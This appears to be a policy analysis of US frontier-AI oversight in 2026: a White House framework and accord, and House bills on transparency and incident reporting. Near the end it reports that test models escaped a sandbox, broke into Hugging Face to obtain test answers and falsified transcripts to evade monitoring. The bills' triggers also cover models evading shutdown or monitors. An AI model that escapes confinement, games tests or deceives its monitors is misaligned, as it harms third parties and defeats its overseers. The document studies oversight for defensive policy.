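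On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick explained publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (Bove, 2026).

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals. It did not call them conditions for lifting the controls, but its newest product had been unavailable for 18 days, which weakened its bargaining position.

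According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. DW identifies the company as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. It was formally free to refuse, but few companies would have wanted to so soon after the government had forced a competitor's product off the market.

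The episode is only a partial test of voluntary review because officials had not yet finished the framework. But Anthropic's red-teaming with the government before launch did not prevent the suspension, and officials learned of the jailbreak only after the model was on sale. Anthropic nonetheless argued that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. One bill in Congress would allow such a suspension only under a statute.

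### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), of Fortune, reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish it.

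The public therefore has the text of the June order and some press accounts based on unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the most detail:

| | Published in the June order | Reported in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified level of cyber capability | Closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
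| Version for review | Not specified | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models; the order names no agency to run the review | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Security during review | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, with no details | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
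| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | No list disclosed |

Nolan reads the limit on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff, who often use a model inside the company long before its release. However, the reported wording is brief and could also refer to government employees.

The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange omission on security grounds, since developers cannot recall these models once they are released. Nolan notes that it also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would probably have had little influence on their developers. Some American companies that publish weights fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

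Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies that officials did not brief would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Two critics who disagree about regulation both disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who considers the scheme more arbitrary than Biden's, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies can read it. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

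If the benchmarks were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. These are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, but they apply much less to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model and what happens to the results.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

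Eight weeks after that meeting, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

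The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main terms. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
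2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and best practices. For now, there is no government-appointed auditor and no single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This weakens the third layer considerably, because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" is measuring them against the company's own intentions. If a company decided to monitor its models only once a month, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring worked as intended.

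Under the accord, test results and audit findings go to the company's board, which is another difference from the compulsory scheme of 2024. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish this information or send it to a federal agency, so a company could carry out all four without telling the government anything new about its models.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but said they would take the steps regardless. On 3 December, officials and companies set target dates running from the end of that month to the end of January. These are the first specific promises that outsiders can check.

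### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of it within 60 days. The order did not require developers to report anything.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials assigned to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, gave the group no power to demand information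 from companies.

The Force could still change what developers report. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force's members will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing powers. The Fable episode exposed this problem when a warning about one company's model reached officials through another company. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton has said the group will also look at steps Congress might take. He expects oversight to develop through discussion, and compared it to how banks and their regulators developed financial risk models together.

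Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organization writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them. It could supply the common audit standards that the accord lacks, although the audited companies would have a large say in those standards.

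The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, be its main contact with Clayton's group and advise on legislation. Its stated targets are foreign governments, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. Its announced duties do not include collecting safety tests from developers.

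Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement.

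## Bills that would make test results public

Under the voluntary arrangements of 2025 and 2026, safety test results stay with the companies, their boards and federal testers. Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives would require developers to publish some of them, but the House has passed neither. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would leave the details to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) specifies most of the details itself and covers only catastrophic risk.

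### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the FTC one year from enactment to set disclosure requirements. The FTC would decide both what companies must tell the commission and what they must tell the public, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill. Her office's concerns include the use of AI models in health, lending, housing and law enforcement. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on 26 March 2026 with one Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. He and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had introduced an earlier version in December 2023, which lapsed at the end of that Congress.

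LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), a summary of the bill, introduces it as a rule for models with more than 10 million monthly users. That is only one of four tests, and a company comes under the rules if its model meets any of them:

- the model has more than 10 million monthly users;
- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads;
- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations;
- it poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, in the wording of the law firm Alston & Bird.

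A frontier model with 5,000 customers would therefore qualify because of its compute, and a popular chatbot would qualify because of its number of users, even if its developer had used a hundredth as much compute. The model must also have at least one billion parameters, far fewer than the tens of billions in Biden's order.

The bill exempts fully open-source models but, according to LegisLetter, does not fully define the term. Some developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, and the FTC would have to decide whether such models qualify. If they do, the developers whose models are hardest to withdraw after release would not have to publish test results.

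Each company under the rules would disclose where its training data came from and whether it keeps what users type. It would state the model's purpose, known weaknesses, release date and supported languages, and explain how it tracks incidents. It would also report how the model performs on questions about weapons, national security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The tests would also cover medical advice, elections, law enforcement, loans, housing, education, hiring and public services, as well as effects on minors and on people aged 65 and older. LegisLetter's list of disclosures does not include how a company protects its model weights.

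A fixed list of subjects would let readers compare one company's model with another's if the FTC also standardized the tests. But the FTC would decide how much detail to require, so members of Congress would vote on the list without knowing how much companies would have to disclose about each subject. For the model that broke into 3 of 50 practice machines with its safeguards on and 31 with them off, the FTC could accept one sentence about the score of 3, or it could require both scores and a description of the set-up.

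Companies would post the information on their own websites in plain language and send it to a central FTC site in machine-readable form. They could withhold details whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, the public or national security, or break federal law, but would have to identify and justify each redaction. LegisLetter does not list trade secrets among the permitted grounds. Small businesses and companies less than a year old would get a three-month grace period before penalties applied. The rules would take effect 90 days after the FTC completed them, so if the bill became law on 1 February 2027 and the commission took the full year allowed to write them, companies would have to start complying on 1 May 2028.

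The bill has not advanced since the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee in March, and according to LegisLetter, none of the committee's 54 members has cosponsored it. Beyer may have more help in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues report that in November he became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to write AI bills.

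### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft had four titles, covering frontier AI governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that objected to its limits on state law. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

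If introduced as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. The sponsors therefore split it up. Most of it became the eleven bills that the Science Committee approved that summer, and the safety rules for frontier models went to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the act on 23 July with two more members from each party. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said in the press release that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

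The sponsors had changed a good deal in seven weeks:

| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed to count as a frontier developer | More than $50 million | None |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
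| Outside review | Licensed assessors, every six months, for every company that must publish a framework | A yearly compliance audit for those companies, with licensed assessors only for the largest |
| Catastrophic risk | Need not come from a single incident | Must come from a single incident |
| Federal overseer | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
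| Transparency and audit duties | End after three years unless Congress renews them | No end date |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's revenue floor, definition of catastrophic risk and whistleblower rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes CAISI's role and the three-year limit, and reports that the draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years.

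Removing the revenue floor closes a gap in the draft. A company that had not yet sold anything could have raised billions from investors and trained the most powerful model in the world without having to disclose anything to the public.

Other changes weakened the bill. Its $1 billion threshold applies to single incidents, so a developer could leave out of its assessments the danger that criminals would use a model to commit a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, or $2 billion in total. Dropping the whistleblower protections also weakened a scheme that relies on companies' own reports, since employees are often the only people who know that a report is misleading.

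LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption of state law and stronger federal powers. In July the sponsors partly made both changes by limiting preemption to three subjects, though with no end date, and adding a federal power to suspend dangerous models.

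### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, divides companies into three tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
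| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

On the first day of each month, a company adds up its figures for the previous 36 months. AI spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating models, however the company accounts for it. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

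A company must meet both the investment and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that has spent $8 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million stays in the lowest tier, where it doesn't have to publish a framework or arrange an audit. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in the press release that tying coverage to AI investment would spare startups, but the revenue test also spares startups that invest enormous sums.

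A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, which the sponsors define as companies linked to it by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns the developer directly, so the parent's revenue might not count toward the threshold. This looks like a drafting error, but a company close to a threshold would have a strong reason to rely on it.

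The compute count is clearer than the one BIS proposed in 2024, because it adds any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification to the original training run. It is less clear how the count applies to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. If the original developer's compute counts toward the small company's total, a few days of fine-tuning could make that company a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer seems to be based on the compute that a company used itself, but the text is ambiguous.

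The Under Secretary can raise the compute and financial thresholds but cannot lower them. Raising the compute threshold would limit how many models the act covers as more of them exceed 10^26 operations. But the sponsors also tell the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithms and hardware, and better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If a dangerous model needed just 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring its developer under the act.

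### The published framework

Large and very large developers would have to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. Each would have until one year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later. The framework must apply to all the company's frontier models and explain how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses its models against them;
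- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in outside assessors;
- protects nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- keeps the framework up to date, builds accepted standards into it and makes sure that staff follow it.

Under the clause on model weights, a company would describe how it secures them, which is the lowest of the five degrees of disclosure. The bill doesn't require the company to give a copy of the weights to the public or the Commerce Department. The company could also black out any detail that would help a thief, so the public would probably see only the general approach.

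The clause covers only "nonpublic" weights, because a developer can no longer guard weights it has published. Under a separate provision, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, after which the developer must publish a new report on the model's risks. The bill gives open-source developers no exemption like the one in H.R. 8094.

Each company would choose its own risk thresholds, at least at first. One might treat a model as dangerous if it helps a novice with any step in making a biological weapon, and another only if it helps with every step. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Those requirements could narrow the differences, but the bill would not require the Under Secretary to set common thresholds.

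Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any update. A company that makes a significant change must publish its reasons within 30 days. It can loosen a safeguard when a competitor is about to overtake it, if it explains why and stays above the federal minimum.

### The transparency report

Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Obernolte's office calls these reports "model cards", the industry's name for documents many developers already publish. The reports would include routine details such as a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions.

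The more important part covers catastrophic risk. The developer must report each assessment of that risk that it carried out under its framework, the results, how far it used outside assessors, and any other steps it took under the framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

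- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with help that is not publicly available;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer that tested its model's hacking ability twice, with the safeguards on and off, would therefore have two assessments to report. If it published only the score of 3 out of 50, it would risk breaking another rule, which forbids it to knowingly "convey a false impression" about anything the report must cover. The rule allows reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer would not have to publish the logs or the full set-up, because the bill calls the report's contents "summaries". Readers would learn both scores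 but might not have enough information to check them.

The bill does not require any particular test, and this matters most for companies in the lowest tier. They must report the assessments they made under their framework, but they do not need a framework. A small frontier developer without one could publish a report that gives its model's release date and languages but no test results. The sponsors could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to assess its models for catastrophic risk before release.

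A report is due only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about it, although large developers would have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

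A limited release to customers counts, so a developer that gives a model to selected banks a month before the public must report by the earlier date. If the release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can instead send the report to the Under Secretary by that date and publish it when the model first becomes available without those confidentiality conditions.

Disclosures under the FRONTIER Act would show what a company had found about a few extreme dangers, using methods the company chose, while those under H.R. 8094 would show how the model handles a long list of subjects, including loans and medical advice, in whatever detail the FTC required. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a September paper in which the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, notes that industry proposals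 for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, has the same limit, since it would not require a developer to report that its model had unfairly rejected thousands of loan applicants.

### Redactions and the unredacted copy

Before it publishes a framework, a transparency report or an audit report, a developer can remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or its methods of preventing risk. It can also do so to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then do three things:

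1. describe in the published version what kind of information it removed, and why;
2. keep the removed information for at least five years;
3. send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary.

Suppose a company finds that its model can help with one difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. It could publish the finding that the model gives significant help with biological weapons, but black out the name of the step and the prompts that produced the help. Officials would still have those details.

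Officials can compare the unredacted copy with the public one, which discourages companies from hiding embarrassing results behind vague claims of secrecy. But the bill has no procedure for making a developer restore what it wrongly removed from a transparency report. For the separate assessments of very large developers, the bill allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and lets officials ask the Under Secretary to review them. Neither safeguard applies to transparency reports, although the Under Secretary may write rules on how companies justify redactions.

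The sponsors exempt those separate assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but, in a similar omission, do not mention the unredacted copies of the other documents. The act already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would probably cover most of what companies remove. But companies that worried about leaks from BIS in 2024 would presumably want an express exemption.

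### The yearly compliance audit

Large and very large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would need experience with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

The company must give auditors timely access to the records, staff and systems that the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of everything it has published. It can require auditors to work on its premises and take no copies or notes away. This helps protect model weights, because auditors can examine how the company stores them without creating another copy that could be stolen.

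The auditor's report states whether the company substantially complied with its framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. It also describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. The text is inconsistent about what the Under Secretary can see, because the audit provisions give access only to the redacted report, while the general rule on redactions entitles the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a company publishes.

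Like the outside review in the White House accord, this audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, but the FRONTIER Act is stricter. It requires frameworks to meet the federal minimum and makes it illegal for a company to depart from its framework, so a published audit could provide evidence for a penalty. Licensed assessors, called independent verification organizations, judge whether the framework is good enough, but only very large developers must hire them.

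The first audit may reveal little because a company has the same deadline for hiring its auditor as for publishing its framework. The auditor might start work when the framework is only days old and there are few decisions to examine.

Miranda Bogen, who leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that outside testers can change companies' behavior without other tools. The compliance auditor can recommend improvements but cannot order them, so pressure on the company would come from readers of the published report and from officials who can go to court.

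### A worked example

Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027. On 1 June 2028 a company finds that it has passed both financial tests for the first time, having earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. It is about to finish training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the compute threshold, and plans to release the model on 15 October.

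The company is a large frontier developer, since it passes the tests of $50 million and $1 billion. It falls short of both $5 billion and $10 billion, so it is not a very large one. It would have to publish:

1. **By 30 August 2028**, its frontier AI framework, including its risk thresholds and its account of how it secures model weights.
2. **By 15 October 2028**, a transparency report on the new model, with each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework and its results.
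3. **Within 30 days of receiving each yearly audit**, a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor delivers the first report on 1 February 2029, the company has until 3 March.
4. **Within 30 days of any significant change to the framework**, its reasons for the change.

The company must also publish any other updates to its framework, and describe and justify the redactions in each document. By 30 August it must register with the Commerce Department and disclose its main owners, and the department will add it to a public list of large frontier developers. The public would not see the unredacted documents or the company's confidential reports on incidents and internal use.

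The June draft would have required less of the same company. Its revenue averages about $67 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold, so it would have had to publish the transparency report but not a framework or an audit. H.R. 8094 would cover the company because of its model's training compute, and the company would have to publish whatever the FTC required about training data and test results.

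If the company had earned $45 million over the 36 months instead of $200 million, it would fall into the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, even though its model would be just as dangerous. The Act would no longer require the framework or the audit, and without a framework, the company's transparency report might contain no risk assessments.

### The rewrite of November 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November. Saxena reports that Obernolte thought the bill could then join the eleven others in a single package, ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterm elections of early November. When those majorities take over in January, the bill's sponsors will trade positions, with Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

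According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, Trahan spent part of November reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and it would expand safety incident reporting. Companies would also face new disclosure and audit requirements when they use AI systems to build further models largely without people (recursive self-improvement).

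The requirements on self-improvement would address a weakness in the July text. A company may never release a model that it uses to design the model's successor, so under the July text it might never have to publish a report on that model. It is not yet clear whether the new disclosures would go to the public or only to the Commerce Department.

Without Obernolte, the bill could lose Republican votes, which it will still need in the Senate, and perhaps also the signature of a President who has tried to weaken state AI laws. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both houses pass it before then, Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill.

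## Bills that would require confidential reports

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents and the risks of models they use internally. Licensed assessors would report on the largest companies. The public would not see this information, at least at first. Two other House bills would require incident reports, one to Commerce and the other to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress has not passed any of the three bills.

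### Incident reports

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorized access to the model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or copying of them;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true;
- "loss of control" of the model;
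- deception by the model against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If it discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The sponsors probably meant this as an extra duty, but they worded it as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a developer could argue that telling law enforcement replaces reporting to Commerce.

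A developer's report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary can require more information by regulation. Members of the public can use the same confidential channel, so employees can report what their company has not. But the Under Secretary has to review only the developers' reports, and the bill does not protect employees from retaliation.

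The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would apply more broadly, with no compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would then have to report an incident to the Secretary within seven days, or sooner if the incident posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

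Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Developers would have to report some dangers before anything had gone wrong. They would report a model that tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. They would also report credible attempts to steal model weights, and any ability that could seriously speed up cyberattacks or the making of weapons. They would have to report a model that could speed up AI research without being prompted to if they believed this had serious implications for security or safety.

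A developer would also have to report near misses in which only luck or some other circumstance outside its safeguards prevented serious harm. For example, it would have to report that a model gave a customer complete instructions for making a nerve agent, even if the customer happened to be a chemist who alerted the company and nobody was hurt.

Companies may hesitate to describe their own failures to the government. Moran's bill therefore bars the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and prevents governments from using the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. It is unclear whether these exceptions would let officials order a repair if a report revealed a flaw in how a company stored its weights. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable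 protection.

On 23 July 2026, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced another bill that would require incident reports. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill covers AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. They would have to report a system that:

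- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the sponsors call a "loss-of-control scenario".

A company would not have to report any of these events if they happened during red-teaming or other structured testing. It also would not have to report that a foreign spy had copied its weights, because every item on the list concerns something the AI system does.

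| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Commerce, or law enforcement if life is at imminent risk | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 15 days |
| Theft of weights by a person | Reportable | Reportable, as are credible attempts | Not reportable |
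| Dangerous ability, with no incident | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Maximum civil penalty for each day | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |

If a company learned at 9 am on a Monday that spies had copied its weights, it would have until 9 am on Thursday to report the theft under the FRONTIER Act and until the following Monday under Moran's own bill. A thief can copy even a very large model in an afternoon, so neither deadline would let officials stop the theft, though a report could still help them trace the thief.

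Meeting a short deadline also takes up the time of staff who are dealing with the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that a company could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with its response. Moran's bill takes a similar approach by requiring supplemental reports as the company learns more. The FRONTIER Act lets a company amend its report but does not clearly require it to.

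#### Preserving weights and records

The Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve a model's weights and telemetry (data a system automatically records about how it runs) for investigators, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In the bill's text, however, this duty begins only when Homeland Security issues an emergency order. The company would keep the material itself and would not have to send investigators a copy of the weights.

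During the 15 days it has to report, a company could retrain the model and delete its logs without breaking this rule. Investigators could not then test the version involved in the incident. The sponsors could prevent this by starting the duty when a company learns of an incident. Storing the weights would cost little, since even a trillion of them fit on a portable drive, but the logs of a large system could take up far more space.

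### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the wording of these triggers matters. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

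Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

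The FRONTIER Act would apply only if at least one of the models involved was a frontier model. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that public data does not confirm whether the research model passed 10^26 operations. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the research model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", but scale could mean parameter count rather than training compute.

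#### The four triggers

If the models did pass the threshold, the most likely ground for a report is loss of control. The agents left the environment OpenAI had confined them to and attacked another company, and OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own test. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives a non-lawyer's opinion that any escape from a sandbox would count.

But the bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI could argue that a developer loses control only when it can no longer shut a model down. It could also argue that a test of an unreleased model should not count, but the text gives this argument little support. The bill refers to loss of control over "a deployed model" when it lists the state reporting rules it would override, but its own reporting trigger omits the word "deployed". The bill also excludes certain tests from the deception trigger but not from the loss-of-control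 trigger.

The Under Secretary may not be able to define "incident" by regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the bill does not expressly grant the power to define the term. A court might have to decide what it means after a company has failed to report.

On **deception**, a developer could honestly decide either way. LawAI notes that some of the agents successfully falsified their transcripts, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests meant to provoke deception probably would not apply. It is harder to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy under similar wording in state laws, because the attack caused limited financial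 harm and no injuries. But a model that can break into a company without instructions has an ability that could do far more damage elsewhere.

It is unclear whether there was **unauthorized access to weights**. Axios reports that the agents reached things including credentials, internal data and code, but does not mention weights. The agents' administrator access may have included weight files, and opening one without permission would count even if they copied nothing.

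The trigger for **catastrophic harm** would not apply, since the intrusion came nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore probably have required a report, though mainly because of an undefined term. That is still better than California's law, which requires reports of weight theft and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI recommends that California require reports of events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could make the same change, which would leave developers less room to dispute whether an event must be reported.

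#### When the clock would have started

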